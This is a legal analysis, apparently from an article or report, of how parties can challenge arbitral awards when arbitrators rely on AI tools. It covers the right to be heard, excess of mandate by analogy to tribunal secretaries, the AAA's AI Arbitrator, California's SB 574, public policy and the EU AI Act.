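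The European Court found the proceedings unfair by five votes to four. The expert had answered the same question the domestic court had to decide, in a technical field the judges did not know, so his report was likely to have a "preponderant influence" on their view of the facts. The parents could therefore have commented effectively only before he filed it. Three of the dissenters pointed out that the parents had had more than three years to criticize the report or hire their own expert.

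The majority also refused to set a general rule that parties must be allowed to attend an expert's interviews or see every document the expert used. The case concerned a state court, and for arbitrators it is persuasive authority at most.

Still, the majority's reasons show when late disclosure of AI output would be least adequate. A tool might analyze thousands of project records and conclude that the contractor caused 60 percent of a delay, when the contractor's share is the very question the arbitrator has to decide and the arbitrator cannot redo the analysis. A printout sent a week before the award gives the contractor little to work with, because the contractor had no say in which records the tool read or what question the arbitrator asked. If the tool instead summarizes a statute, a week is probably enough, because both sides and the arbitrator can read the statute themselves.

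The Singapore Court of Appeal (2021) took a similar view of timing in *CAJ v CAI*, a construction case. The contractors raised a new defense in their written closing submissions, and the owner replied in its own. The court held that this chance to reply was not enough, because the owner had no chance to bring evidence against the new defense.

A party that does see AI output during the arbitration should object immediately. The same judgment repeats a warning against "hedging", which means keeping quiet about a fatal flaw in the process and raising it only if the award goes against you. The owner avoided this by objecting in its closing submissions, even though it also answered the defense on the merits.

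### What a tribunal may use without asking

The winning party can argue that if an arbitrator may consult a textbook without telling anyone, the same should apply to a chatbot. Arbitrators read textbooks, look up cases and draw on what they know, and parties often choose them for that knowledge. A shipping arbitrator could not practically disclose every relevant thing learned in thirty years.

Courts let arbitrators add a good deal that the parties did not put forward. In *The Flag Mette* (2018), a ship salvage case, the appeal arbitrator posed a scenario that neither side had raised. Arbitration Law Monthly's *Serious irregularity* reports that the English court found nothing wrong with that. In *LMH v EGK*, a tribunal did its own calculation of loss. Collyer Bristow's *English court dismisses section 68 challenge to calculation of ICC award* (2023) reports that the court found this unsurprising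 and within what reasonable parties would have contemplated.

On questions of fact, courts distinguish between judging the evidence and adding to it. Quadrant Chambers explains in a commentary on *Fleetwood* that a tribunal may use its expertise to assess the parties' evidence. It may also take "judicial notice" of facts so well known that nobody needs to prove them. Moore went well beyond this when he gathered information himself. Halliwell also cited *Fox v Wellfair*, an older case holding that an arbitrator should not use private knowledge to undercut a party's experts without giving them a chance to answer. The judge noted that Moore had also looked at the Irish FA's website, but it is unclear whether that alone would have been a breach.

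*CAJ v CAI* shows how strict courts can be when a tribunal relies on its own expertise. The tribunal found that the contractors had finished 99 days late but gave them a 25-day extension, citing the evidence and "its experience in these matters". The extension was worth about 20 million Singapore dollars, according to Wang. The Court of Appeal held that relying even partly on "unarticulated experience", which the owner had no opportunity to address, was a breach. It was also hard to see how experience had led to 25 days, because the tribunal seemed to have put the contractors' share of the blame at 25 percent, which would have meant an extension of 74 days.

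Tribunals have more freedom on points of law. In *DJP v DJO* the contractors argued that the 60 uncited authorities concerned only established principles already at issue, and the court did not reject that description. Menon said that if the authorities had been the only complaint, and none had been decisive, it might have been right to ask whether they had caused any prejudice. But a tribunal may not decide on a legal point that a party had no reason to expect. Mondaq's *High Court allows a rare s68 challenge to arbitral award* describes a successful English challenge by a claimant who complained that nobody had asked whether two contract clauses released the defendant from liability.

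So the reply works when an arbitrator uses a chatbot to find legal support for points the parties have argued. It is weaker for facts, because parties who appoint an engineer agree to have their evidence judged using an engineer's experience, not whatever a model absorbed in training. An arbitrator can at least explain where a belief about turbine prices comes from and let the parties test it, but often nobody can do this for a figure that a model produced from its training data.

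### Four hard cases

In the dispute over late turbine parts, the supplier's defense is that the buyer complained too late.

The arbitrator works from an AI summary of the buyer's brief that leaves out the buyer's best argument, which is that the supplier knew about the delay and promised to pay for it, so prompt notice would have served no purpose. The four-step argument does not help the buyer here, because the tool added nothing. The buyer has to rely on the tribunal's duty to consider the buyer's main arguments. Cain, Spence and colleagues, writing about a tool that summarizes filings for arbitrators, likewise say that parties have a right to a decision on their actual submissions.

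*DJP v DJO* offers some support. The respondent argued that the contractors had kept no proper records of their extra costs. The tribunal copied its account of the respondent's case from the earlier awards and left this argument out, and the court took the omission as a sign that the tribunal had not grappled with the case before it. But the omission was one of many such signs. A tribunal does not have to discuss every argument, and it may have left one out only because it found the argument weak. The turbine buyer would have a much stronger challenge if the award contained a sentence such as "the buyer offers no explanation for its delay", because no arbitrator who had read the brief could have written that.

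Catching the omission before the award would be better. Mondaq's *AI arbitrators have now arrived at least in some cases* describes a step in the AAA's AI Arbitrator process where the parties check whether the system has their evidence and arguments right before it drafts anything.

The ruling on notice periods that a research tool found, and that cost the buyer its claim, may well be genuine even though neither side cited it. If the ruling only confirms that a buyer must complain within a reasonable time, and both sides argued about what was reasonable, the buyer probably has no grounds to challenge the award. But if, under the ruling, a buyer who accepts late goods without a written protest loses the claim however soon it complains afterwards, the award is a surprise decision, even though the precedent is real. Nobody had argued about written protest, and the buyer might have shown that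 it did protest, or that a later court had rejected the rule. The buyer can discover the problem by comparing the award's citations with those in the briefs.

**The market fact from training data.** The buyer wins this time, and the arbitrator has to value the electricity the buyer could not generate. Neither side has proved a daily figure. A chatbot gives 40,000 euros a day as typical for a plant of that size, and the arbitrator awards that amount for each day of delay. This is the clearest breach of the four cases. The supplier has to pay an amount based on a fact that appears in no testimony or exhibit, much like the owner in *CAJ v CAI*. Disclosing the figure alone would hardly have helped, since the supplier can't test it without knowing its source.

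The result would probably be different if the buyer's expert had said 60,000 and the supplier's 20,000, and the arbitrator had weighed both reports and settled on 40,000. Reasonable parties expect an arbitrator to choose a figure between those of their experts. Even if a chatbot had suggested the same figure, the supplier would struggle to show that the arbitrator had denied it a chance to address anything important.

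A buyer loses an arbitration. Its brief had five headings, and the award has the same five in the same order, follows the buyer's wording closely, and rejects every point. The buyer suspects that the arbitrator uploaded its brief to an AI system and told the system to argue the opposite.

The structure alone gives the buyer very little basis for a challenge. In *DJP v DJO*, Menon worried that a tribunal that copied from a party's submissions might have adopted that party's position without thinking. Here the tribunal rejected the buyer's position. If anything, the headings suggest that the buyer's arguments reached the person or AI that wrote the draft. If the arbitrator gave such an instruction without first deciding the case, the objection is prejudgment or delegation.

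The buyer should check whether each reason given under each heading appears in the supplier's submissions. A model told to refute a brief will produce objections whether or not the other side made them. If the award rejects the third point because the buyer failed to reduce its losses, and the supplier never alleged that, the buyer has the same complaint as P had about the wider package.

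## Excess of mandate when the arbitrator lets a machine decide

A party that has seen and answered everything behind an award may still object that the arbitrator did not make the decision. The right to be heard is of little help with that objection. It belongs under excess of mandate, because the parties gave the mandate to a particular person.

### Deciding too much, and not deciding at all

The mandate ground covers two very different complaints. One is that the arbitrator decided something nobody submitted. Suppose the turbine buyer claims only for late delivery, and the award also makes the supplier pay for defects. A drafting tool could cause this mistake, for example by following older awards that dealt with delay and defects together. To prove the mistake, the supplier needs only the award and the parties' written claims, and doesn't have to show whether a person or a tool wrote the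 extra paragraph.

The other complaint is that the arbitrator left the decision to someone else. The scope ground in the Model Law and the New York Convention fits this complaint badly, because it concerns decisions beyond what the parties submitted, and the award may still answer exactly the question they asked. In a country that follows that wording, a party would do better to argue, as the applicants in Quebec did, that it agreed to a procedure in which this arbitrator would decide. The French ground is broad enough to cover both complaints.

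The duty to decide personally comes from how parties appoint arbitrators. In *Total Support Management (Pty) Ltd and Another v Diversified Health Systems*, a ruling of South Africa's Supreme Court of Appeal, Smalberger (2002) wrote that parties look for someone whose experience and ability they trust, and want that person's judgment. Gary Born writes in his treatise on international arbitration that an arbitrator cannot delegate deciding the case, attending hearings and deliberations, or evaluating the submissions and evidence. The English judge Popplewell (2017) quotes the treatise at length in *P v Q & Ors*.

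An American case shows how much the person deciding can matter. In *Move v. Citigroup* (2016), a company had ranked a candidate first to chair its panel because he presented himself as an experienced lawyer. More than four years after losing, the company learned that he had never held a law license. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit vacated the award because the company had not had a fundamentally fair hearing. The court relied on the ground of prejudicial misbehavior, not excess of powers, and the company did not have to prove that a real lawyer would have ruled differently. A party complaining about AI is in a harder position because its arbitrator is usually qualified, so it has to show that the arbitrator did not make the decision.

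### What courts have let human helpers do

The closest precedents concern secretaries and assistants, and the challengers have mostly lost. In the South African case, the sellers of a pharmacy-benefits business claimed unpaid interest on part of the price. The parties agreed that the arbitrator, Reynolds, an attorney of about forty years' standing, would have an assistant, and they later agreed to pay for the assistant's time. They never settled what the assistant, Milo, would do. After losing, the sellers read the fee schedules and argued that the award was really Milo's.

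Milo had discussed the merits with Reynolds, done research, prepared memoranda and written the first draft of the award while Reynolds was away in Cape Town. Reynolds replied in an affidavit that he had told Milo his views and the intended result before the drafting began. He said he disagreed with parts of the draft and spent 15 hours on it, and that the "proof-reading" on his bill was substantial redrafting. Nobody produced facts to contradict him, and the court upheld the award.

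The court also found that Reynolds had made a serious mistake. He thought both sides had dropped a point about target earnings, although the sellers had raised it in their closing argument. The mistake may have cost the sellers the interest. Smalberger treated the mistake and Milo's role as separate complaints and did not discuss whether the mistake had started in Milo's draft. A party that suspects an AI draft should connect such a mistake to the draft, because a drafter who has not followed the argument is likely to miss a brief reference.

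In *P v Q*, the chairman of a London tribunal meant to ask his secretary for a "reaction to this latest" from one of the parties, but emailed the question to a paralegal at that party's law firm. The party asked the court to remove the other two arbitrators, arguing that they had left three procedural decisions to the secretary. On the longest of these decisions, the secretary had recorded 33 hours, the chairman 45, and the other two arbitrators 10 and 13.5. The judge, Popplewell, thought the two had spent enough time. He wrote that an arbitrator may hear a secretary's views, as a judge hears a law clerk's, if the arbitrator then makes up his or her own mind. He advised tribunals never to ask a secretary for a view on the substance, but held that ignoring this advice does not by itself justify removal.

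That ruling gives only limited support to AI-written awards. It concerned procedural decisions, which the arbitration rules allowed the co-arbitrators to leave to the chairman alone. Popplewell also relied on the chairman's long experience as a judge.

The largest sums were at stake in the Yukos case, where a tribunal in The Hague ordered Russia to pay about 50 billion dollars to shareholders of a bankrupt oil company. The tribunal had introduced its assistant, Valasek, as a contact person. He billed 2,625 hours, against an average of 1,661 for each arbitrator, and linguists hired by Russia attributed much of the awards to him. Puertas and Álvarez, in *The Yukos Appeal Decision on the Role of Arbitral Tribunal's Secretaries*, report that in 2020 the Hague Court of Appeal assumed Valasek had written substantial parts of the awards but still upheld them. Russia had not shown, or even argued,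 that the arbitrators accepted his drafts indiscriminately. The court agreed that the tribunal should have told the parties more about his role, but did not consider this serious enough for annulment.

The Supreme Court of the Netherlands (2021) dismissed Russia's complaint about Valasek with abbreviated reasons but reopened the case on another point. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal later rejected that challenge too, according to RFE/RL's *Dutch Court Rejects Russia's Appeal Against Order To Pay Over $50 Billion*.

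Belgium's Court of Cassation reached a similar result in *Emek* (2023). Under the arbitral institution's guidance, a secretary's notes did not release the tribunal from its duty to review the file "and/or" to draft its decision. The lower court read this as allowing the secretary to draft the award, and the Court of Cassation agreed. The Canadian law firm Singleton Reynolds finds that reading artificial and notes that the institution has since reworded the passage.

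| Court | What the helper did | What the court asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa, Supreme Court of Appeal, 2002 | Research, memoranda, first draft of the award | Did the arbitrator exercise his own judgment in deciding the issues? | Award upheld |
| England, High Court, 2017 | Analysis of submissions, drafting of procedural decisions | Did each arbitrator bring independent judgment and reasonable diligence to the decision? | Arbitrators not removed |
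| Netherlands, Hague Court of Appeal, 2020 | Large parts of the awards (assumed) | Did the tribunal hand over substantive decisions or final responsibility? | Awards upheld |
| Belgium, Court of Cassation, 2023 | Drafting of the award | Did the tribunal review the file and then correct and validate the draft? | Drafting allowed |

None of these courts treated the amount of text a helper wrote as decisive, but their tests differ slightly. An arbitrator can check a draft for errors and take responsibility for it without asking whether the other side should have won. That might satisfy the Dutch and Belgian courts, but the English and South African tests require the arbitrator to make their own judgment.

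With human helpers the difference has rarely mattered, because the arbitrators could say they had a view before they saw the draft. Reynolds had told Milo the result. The two arbitrators in *P v Q* said they had first read the papers and formed a preliminary view. Puertas and Álvarez take the Yukos ruling to allow substantive drafting if the arbitrators give guidance beforehand and scrutinize the text afterwards. An arbitrator who uploads the case file and asks who should win has given no guidance, so these precedents offer much less protection.

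Sheehan's rule in Quebec is stricter because it requires the chosen arbitrator to write the decision. Clerks may still help, but Sheehan might well have found that Milo's first draft exceeded the help his rule allows.

### How a chatbot differs from a clerk

The parties in these cases knew that the helper existed. Smalberger could even infer from the hourly fee the sellers had accepted for Milo that they expected him to do more than secretarial work. When an arbitrator uses a chatbot without telling anyone, a court has no similar evidence of what the parties expected. Arbitrators may come to argue that everybody now expects them to use AI. That could be a fair argument for using it in research or transcription, but it is a poor one for letting software choose the winner when the parties chose a person to decide.

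Arbitral institutions also generally hold secretaries to the same standards of independence and impartiality as the tribunal, according to Singleton Reynolds, so a secretary who used to work for the turbine supplier would have to disclose it. Software has no such duties, and the arbitrator may not know whether its developer does business with one of the parties.

If Reynolds doubted a case in one of Milo's memoranda, he could also ask where Milo had found it. Milo had a reputation to protect and good reason to admit a guess. A chatbot will answer the same question, but its answer is more generated text and may not describe how it produced the citation.

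This last difference matters less to the losing party than it might seem. In South Africa and England, the judges relied on the arbitrators' own accounts of what the helper had done. The Yukos tribunal refused to provide even a rough breakdown of Valasek's work. Bird & Bird's *English court rules on the role of tribunal secretaries* reports that the court in *P v Q* also refused to order disclosure of the tribunal's documents, which it would do only "in the very rarest of cases, if ever". But an exchange with a chatbot, unlike most conversations with a clerk, often leaves a transcript. A party that obtained it could learn far more about the machine's role than Russia learned about Valasek's.

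The clerk analogy is least convincing on the question of influence. Popplewell trusted an experienced judge not to give in to a junior assistant's suggestions, but an arbitrator who thinks the software knows more law than they do has less reason to resist its suggestions.

### Whether software can receive a delegation

Some lawyers would reject the comparison because delegating means giving authority to someone who can accept and exercise it, and software can do neither. An arbitrator who uses a spreadsheet to calculate interest is not accused of delegating the calculation. On this view, an arbitrator who signs a machine's draft has made the decision, however badly. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* is close to this position when it describes the AAA's system as a "supervised workflow" and denies that it is a robot judge.

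Letting a machine decide is not delegation in the strict sense, but it still breaks the arbitrator's promise to decide. An arbitrator who tosses a coin gives it no authority, yet the parties do not get the judgment they were promised. Popplewell's test already covers such cases, because the main question is whether the arbitrator has abrogated or impaired the decision-making function, and what replaced the arbitrator's judgment is secondary.

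A party that suspects AI would be wiser to argue only that the arbitrator failed to decide. In Yukos, Russia argued that the tribunal had failed to comply with its mandate, and also that the panel was irregular because Valasek had become a "fourth arbitrator". The second argument makes some sense for a lawyer who worked on the case for years, but it is much harder to make about software that nobody could have appointed.

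### From checking citations to signing a draft

After the Quebec ruling, Law360 asked how much reliance on AI is too much. The helper cases point to what the arbitrator did before and after the tool produced its text, and no page count or percentage can answer the question.

If the arbitrator in the turbine dispute writes the award and uses a tool to check the citations, neither party has grounds to complain of an excess of mandate. The same is probably true if the tool generates a counterargument and the arbitrator considers it. Popplewell described deciding as an iterative process, and considering other views is part of it.

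An arbitrator who reads the whole file and then has a tool write up the decision may be safer than one who writes every word but has read only the tool's summary. Popplewell allowed a secretary to analyze submissions, but the arbitrators in that case had also read them. The guidance in the Belgian case required the tribunal to review the file personally. Practitioners seem to have had similar doubts about human secretaries. In a 2012 survey that Popplewell cites, 45.2 percent of respondents favored letting secretaries draft parts of an award, but only 38.7 percent favored letting them analyze the parties' submissions.

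An arbitrator might decide that the buyer complained too late, set out the reasons in one page, and have the tool expand them to twenty. This is close to what Milo did, and outside Quebec the award should survive a challenge if the arbitrator revises the draft. The risk is that the tool adds reasons the arbitrator never had, and that an arbitrator who skims the draft signs them too.

The hardest case is an arbitrator who reads the file, forms no firm view, asks the tool for a reasoned decision, finds it convincing and signs. This probably satisfies the Dutch test, since the arbitrator checked the draft and took responsibility for it. Under the English test, it depends on whether the arbitrator exercised any independent judgment in reading the draft. Singleton Reynolds warn that a draft award frames the issues for its reader and may predispose them to one side, even when a human secretary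 wrote it. An arbitrator who had also asked for a draft in the buyer's favor and compared the two could much more credibly claim to have decided the case.

An arbitrator who signs the draft unread fails every one of these tests, and the losing party's only problem is proving it.

### Agreeing to a machine's preliminary decision

Since the mandate comes from the parties, they can presumably change it, but how far is uncertain. Smalberger wrote that an arbitrator must perform the duties alone "unless the parties agree otherwise", and a few lines later that an assistant may in no circumstances usurp the decision. He did not have to reconcile the two statements, because nobody in that case had agreed to let Milo decide.

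Article 1450 of the French code of civil procedure, in the version adopted in 2011, allows only a natural person to act as arbitrator, so the parties to a domestic arbitration cannot appoint a program even if both want to. The code does not extend this article to international arbitration, where the position is less clear. In either case, a human arbitrator may still use software.

The AAA's AI Arbitrator avoids this difficulty by keeping a human who signs the award. The AAA and its international division, the ICDR, launched the system in November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties that need no live witnesses. The system learned from more than 1,500 past awards, according to Mayer Brown (2025), who point out that the restriction to documents excludes cases that turn on a witness's credibility. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) govern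 the process, and the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes the work that happens out of the parties' sight:

1. The claimant files online and pays $2,500. The respondent has ten business days to agree to the process. If it refuses and the contract provides for AAA arbitration, the case follows the ordinary route.
2. Both sides file written arguments and evidence. The system summarizes them, and the parties correct or comment on the summaries.
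3. The system selects a human arbitrator from the AAA's roster. A party may object for reasons such as bias, in which case the system appoints someone else.
4. The system summarizes the key issues for the arbitrator, who can edit the summaries. It then analyzes each issue, and the arbitrator can give it feedback.
5. The system drafts an award with brief reasons. The arbitrator may approve, edit or rewrite any part of it.
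6. The arbitrator signs the award, normally within five business days of the parties' deadline for commenting on the summaries.

The parties never see the issue analyses or the draft award. By choosing the process, they consent "to have the AI Arbitrator make a preliminary decision", which the human arbitrator then reviews, revises as needed, validates and finalizes. The American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the version in force at launch, did not include the words "revising as needed". Adding them helps the association, because an arbitrator who could only validate the AI's decision would hardly be deciding the case.

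This consent defeats most objections to a machine-written draft. A party that agreed to a preliminary decision by AI cannot complain that the arbitrator started from one, or that the draft framed the issues. The usual reason for requiring the arbitrator to decide personally is also weaker here, because the parties choose the software, which then selects the arbitrator.

The rules require the arbitrator to review the draft and to act diligently and in good faith, so the parties do not agree to an arbitrator who signs without reading. The rules also limit the system and the arbitrator to the arguments and evidence in the parties' submissions. A losing party could therefore still complain that the arbitrator did not read the draft, or that the decision relied on a market price found in neither side's submissions. Proving that the arbitrator did not read the draft would be very difficult, because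 the parties agree not to call the arbitrator or any AAA employee to testify, and the AAA decides which case documents are too confidential to release.

Little is known about how the process works in practice. In October 2025, before the launch, the American Arbitration Association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator* cited "early testing" in which cases finished 20 to 25 percent faster and cost at least 35 percent less. The AAA's product page now gives the same figures as "early results". Yet according to Quinn Emanuel (2026), the system had issued no awards by March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. The 20 to 25 percent figure is also inconsistent with the AAA's estimate, reported by Bloomberg Government, that a case would take 30 to 45 days instead of 60 to 75, a cut of at least 40 percent. There seems to have been no public count of awards since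 March, so it is too early to say how often the human arbitrators change the draft, which is what a court would most want to know.

The AAA planned to expand the system anyway. Dechert reported that a simulator for commercial and construction disputes would arrive in June 2026 and that the AI Arbitrator would be extended to other kinds of cases later in the year. Bloomberg Government reports that the AAA expects to include consumer and employment disputes eventually. Consent would mean less in those disputes if it came from a standard contract that the consumer or employee could not negotiate. Under the February 2026 rules, a respondent can still refuse after receiving a claim, a protection that would matter much more to an employee than to a construction company.

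### California's ban on delegation

In California, agreement between the parties may not be enough. Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 574 on September 30, 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026) reproduces the final text. The law sets no effective date for its arbitration rules, so they should take effect on January 1, 2027, the usual date for California bills signed in 2026.

The new section 1282.1 of the Code of Civil Procedure keeps the arbitrator's existing duties of neutrality, competence and diligence and adds two prohibitions. An arbitrator may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool. An arbitrator also may not rely on AI-generated information "outside the record" without first making appropriate disclosures to the parties and, "as far as practical", letting them comment on its use.

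An earlier version, from January, also required arbitrators to avoid giving AI any task that could influence a procedural or substantive decision, Law360 reported. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, it made arbitrators responsible for every aspect of an award and barred them from assuming that sources exist if the tool could not cite any that others could verify. The final text contains none of these provisions, although GovBuddy's summary still lists the arbitrator's responsibility for the award.

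It is unclear whether the AAA's system complies. The section has no exception for parties who consent, and the AAA's own rules describe the system's output as a preliminary decision. Popplewell said that an arbitrator must keep the function of deciding but may have help with the process. California's legislature banned delegation of any part of the process. Read literally, that ban is stricter than English law and could cover the issue analyses as well as the draft award. The AAA can reply that its arbitrators delegate nothing because they review everything, and that the legislature dropped the clause about tasks that merely influence a decision. This reply is plausible, but a cautious arbitrator in Los Angeles might not want to rely on it before a court has ruled.

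In *SB 574 Advances* (2026), the law firm Farella Braun + Martel expects a parallel ban on delegating the practice of law to do little to deter lawyers from using AI as a tool. The same may be true of arbitrators, at least for research and editing.

The disclosure rule is more useful to a losing party than the ban, because the party does not have to prove that the arbitrator gave up the decision. The rule clearly covers a daily electricity price that a chatbot supplied from its training data. A summary of a party's brief is harder to classify, since the brief is in the record and the summary is not, and so is a machine-written draft award. If courts treat such texts as outside the record, arbitrators will have to disclose much that they now keep private.

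The section does not make a breach a ground for vacating an award. A losing party would have to argue, under California's existing grounds, that the arbitrator exceeded their powers or committed misconduct that substantially prejudiced the party. If the arbitrator took the electricity price from a chatbot and told nobody, the new rule would at least make the misconduct hard to deny, and the parties would then argue about whether it caused substantial prejudice.

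## Public policy as a ground of last resort

A losing party will probably turn to public policy when none of the other grounds fits, or when a statute restricts arbitrators' use of AI without making a breach a ground for annulment, as in California. Public policy is the most broadly worded ground and among the hardest to win on.

### What the award orders and how the tribunal made it

An award can violate public policy through what it orders (substantive) or through how the tribunal reached it (procedural). An award that makes a company pay a promised bribe violates substantive public policy, however fair the hearing was. If the winner bribed the arbitrator, the award violates procedural public policy and should not stand, even if an honest arbitrator would have ordered the same sum.

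Some statutes apply the public policy ground to both the content of an award and the way it was made. The Dutch code, as quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Eco Swiss v Benetton International* (1999), allowed a court to annul an award if the award "or the manner in which it has been made" was contrary to public policy. The English Act also covers the way in which an award "was procured". Quebec's version mostly concerns content. The Quebec Superior Court asked only whether bringing the award into Quebec's legal order would offend public policy, and dealt with defects in the process under a different ground.

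In *Desputeaux v. Éditions Chouette* (2003), a dispute over rights in the children's book character Caillou, the Supreme Court of Canada explained why courts read the substantive side of public policy narrowly. The Quebec Court of Appeal had held that arbitrators must apply rules of public policy correctly, as a court would. The Supreme Court rejected this requirement in passages that the Quebec Superior Court quotes. It reasoned that a judge can check whether an arbitrator applied a rule correctly only by reopening the merits, which the code forbids, and that the requirement would treat arbitration as an inferior kind of justice. The Supreme Court instead asks whether the result the award orders is irreconcilable with fundamental principles, a test Sheehan later applied.

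On the procedural side, the main obstacle is proof. In *Nigeria v P&ID* (2023), the English High Court found that P&ID had used fraud to obtain awards against Nigeria worth about 11 billion dollars with interest. The company had bribed a Nigerian official, given the arbitrators evidence it knew to be false, and kept Nigeria's confidential legal documents. Mayer Brown take the case to require cogent evidence of deliberate deception. The awards ordered damages for breach of a gas contract, which is not unusual, so a court that looked only at the result, as in *Desputeaux*, would have found little to object to.

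### A false legal basis for a lawful order

Suppose the arbitrator in the turbine dispute dismisses the buyer's claim because of a notice rule that a chatbot invented. Courts routinely dismiss late claims, so the order does not offend public policy, even though the rule behind it does not exist. The public policy argument in Quebec failed for much the same reason.

Suppose the contract is part of a scheme in which two manufacturers divide up the European market, and the award orders one of them to pay damages for leaving the scheme. That order may well offend public policy, but it would do so equally if the arbitrator had not used AI. A party whose real objection is to the use of AI therefore has to challenge the process rather than the substance of the award.

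### Whether a machine can adjudicate

The most radical argument is that a machine's decision is not adjudication at all. On this view, a state enforces awards because a person has weighed both sides' arguments and answers for the outcome. The argument has some support in Recital 61 of the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, which describes final decision-making by judges as something that "must remain a human-driven activity". In the Quebec case, Sheehan worried that public confidence would suffer if people came to believe that a "disembodied or opaque machine" had decided a case.

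But the recital concerns judges, and a recital explains a law without creating duties. European legislators have also accepted some automation in out-of-court consumer disputes. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI* (2026), 2025 amendments require a dispute body that uses automated means in its decisions to inform the parties, who can ask for a human to review the outcome. Notice and a review on request would hardly be enough if a machine-made outcome were intolerable in itself. People also agree to be bound by results that nobody reasoned out, as when a contract ties a price to an index.

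The argument is more convincing if it is limited to the special status of awards. A court could treat a program's output as binding under the parties' contract and still refuse to enforce it as an award. The holder of an award can collect in most countries without anyone re-examining the merits, which is a significant privilege to attach to a decision that no person made.

Few parties will need to rely on public policy, because an arbitrator who lets software decide without permission has already breached the agreed procedure or the mandate. The law firm Gleiss Lutz would bring such a case in Germany under the procedural ground, which applies if the breach presumably affected the award. Public policy is useful mainly when the parties had agreed to let the software decide.

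### Invented law and forged evidence

Another argument is that hallucinated authorities resemble forged documents, because both look genuine and can decide a case. French courts have ruled, under international public policy, on falsified evidence that "surprises" the tribunal, and Mayer Brown suggest that they could extend those rulings to AI. Sheehan quotes a Canadian judge, Myers, who wrote that a court decision based on fake laws would be "an egregious miscarriage of justice".

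How far the comparison holds depends on who brought the invented case into the arbitration, and what they knew.

A party that cites a case it knows to be fictitious is in much the same position as one that submits a forged invoice. If the tribunal relies on the fictitious case, the English fraud ground may apply. However, English law bars a party from raising objections it could have discovered with reasonable diligence during the arbitration. Mayer Brown point out that checking a citation takes minutes, so a party that never looked up its opponent's cases may lose the right to object to them.

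A lawyer who files the same case without checking it is careless but not deliberately deceptive, so the fraud argument should fail under the standard in *P&ID*, even though the tribunal was misled just as badly.

When the arbitrator adds the invented case, as in Quebec, there may be no deceiver, and the comparison with forgery then lacks its central element. This is so even though nobody could have objected earlier, since the parties first saw the citation in the award. An English party would do better to argue that the tribunal unfairly relied on material it never put to the parties. If the arbitrator knowingly cited a false authority, that would be a fraud on both parties, and public policy should apply without any comparison with forgery.

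Invented legal authorities also differ from forged evidence. A forged invoice can lead a tribunal to find a debt that never existed, and the tribunal may have no other way to learn the truth. An invented precedent may happen to state the law correctly, and anyone with a legal database can check it. It is therefore easier to show that some invented authorities did no harm, but this doesn't excuse an arbitrator for failing to check them.

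### The EU AI Act's rule for dispute resolution

A losing party might instead argue that the arbitrator or the software company broke a statute, most obviously the EU AI Act. The Act permits "high-risk" systems but attaches its most demanding duties to them, including risk management, technical documentation and human oversight. Point 8(a) of Annex III classifies systems as high-risk if their purpose is to help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. It also covers systems that do similar work in alternative dispute resolution, which means settling disputes outside the courts. Recital 61 limits the second group to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties, which generally includes arbitration but usually excludes mediation.

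Article 6(3) exempts systems that perform only minor tasks, such as a narrow procedural step, preparatory work, or improvements to something a person has already finished. Systems that profile people are not exempt. The examples in the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 concern courts, but the draft extends them to arbitration.

| What the tool is intended to do | Treatment in the draft guidelines |
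|---|---|
| Draft a decision or its reasoning | High-risk |
| Choose precedents by analyzing the facts and suggest how they apply | High-risk |
| Compare a finished draft with the file and list factual points it missed | Exempt |
| Correct the style of a finished draft | Exempt |
| Sort new claims by subject | Exempt |
| Transcribe a hearing | Outside the category |
| Search the evidence and build a chronology without evaluating it | Outside the category |

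Appleton (2026) likewise argued to the Commission that classification should depend on what a system does, and placed in the high-risk zone tools that draft reasoning or propose how authorities apply. Sixteen institutions were more concerned with who bears the duties. Their *Joint submission of international arbitration institutions* (2026) asked the Commission to cover tools used by or for the tribunal in deciding, and to exclude the institutions' own administrative software. The American Arbitration Association's international division signed the submission. The association's AI Arbitrator would still count as high-risk under that proposal, if the Act applies to it, because it analyzes the issues and drafts the award.

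Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on the purpose its provider intends for it, not on how an individual arbitrator uses it. The draft guidelines exclude tools intended for parties and their lawyers, so an arbitrator who uses a lawyer's research tool or a general chatbot may be using a system that its provider never had to treat as high-risk. Article 25 of the Act narrows this gap, because anyone who changes a system's intended purpose so that it becomes high-risk can take on the provider's duties, but it is doubtful that one arbitrator's prompt amounts to such a change.

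The Act's geographical reach is also unsettled. It covers users outside the EU if the system's output "is used in the Union". Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *We Still Need to Talk About the EU AI Act* (2026) asks whether it is enough that one party is based in the EU, or that the winner might enforce the award against assets there. The draft guidelines do not address this question.

A party cannot yet rely on the high-risk duties. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but amendments that took effect a few days earlier postponed them to December 2, 2027, as Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) explains. Under the amended Article 111 in the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties cover a system already on the market by that date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities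 must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. A private arbitrator who keeps using an unchanged tool from 2026 may never be subject to these duties.

### Whether a breach would reach public policy

Even after December 2027, a breach of the Act would not automatically violate public policy. *Eco Swiss* is the leading case on when EU law counts as public policy.

Benetton had licensed two companies to make watches and clocks under its name, then ended the agreement three years early. Arbitrators ordered it to pay them 26.55 million dollars in total. Benetton asked the Dutch courts to annul the awards, arguing that the license divided up markets in breach of European competition law, which nobody had raised in the arbitration. Under Dutch law, a failure to apply competition rules generally did not violate public policy. The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed that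 review of awards should be limited and annulment exceptional. But it held that a court that annuls awards for breach of national public policy must also annul them for breach of the EU ban on anticompetitive agreements. It reasoned that the ban was a fundamental provision, essential to the internal market, and that the treaty made prohibited agreements automatically void.

The comparison with the AI Act is weak, except that a party could say the Act also serves the internal market and protects fundamental rights. The Act is ordinary legislation, not a treaty provision. It punishes breaches with fines and, in Article 86, provides a right to an explanation of some decisions, but it does not make an award void. More importantly, the damages against Benetton gave effect to the forbidden agreement, so a court that enforced them would have helped to carry out the breach. If the turbine arbitrator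 uses a non-compliant drafting tool, an order to pay for late turbines does not continue that breach.

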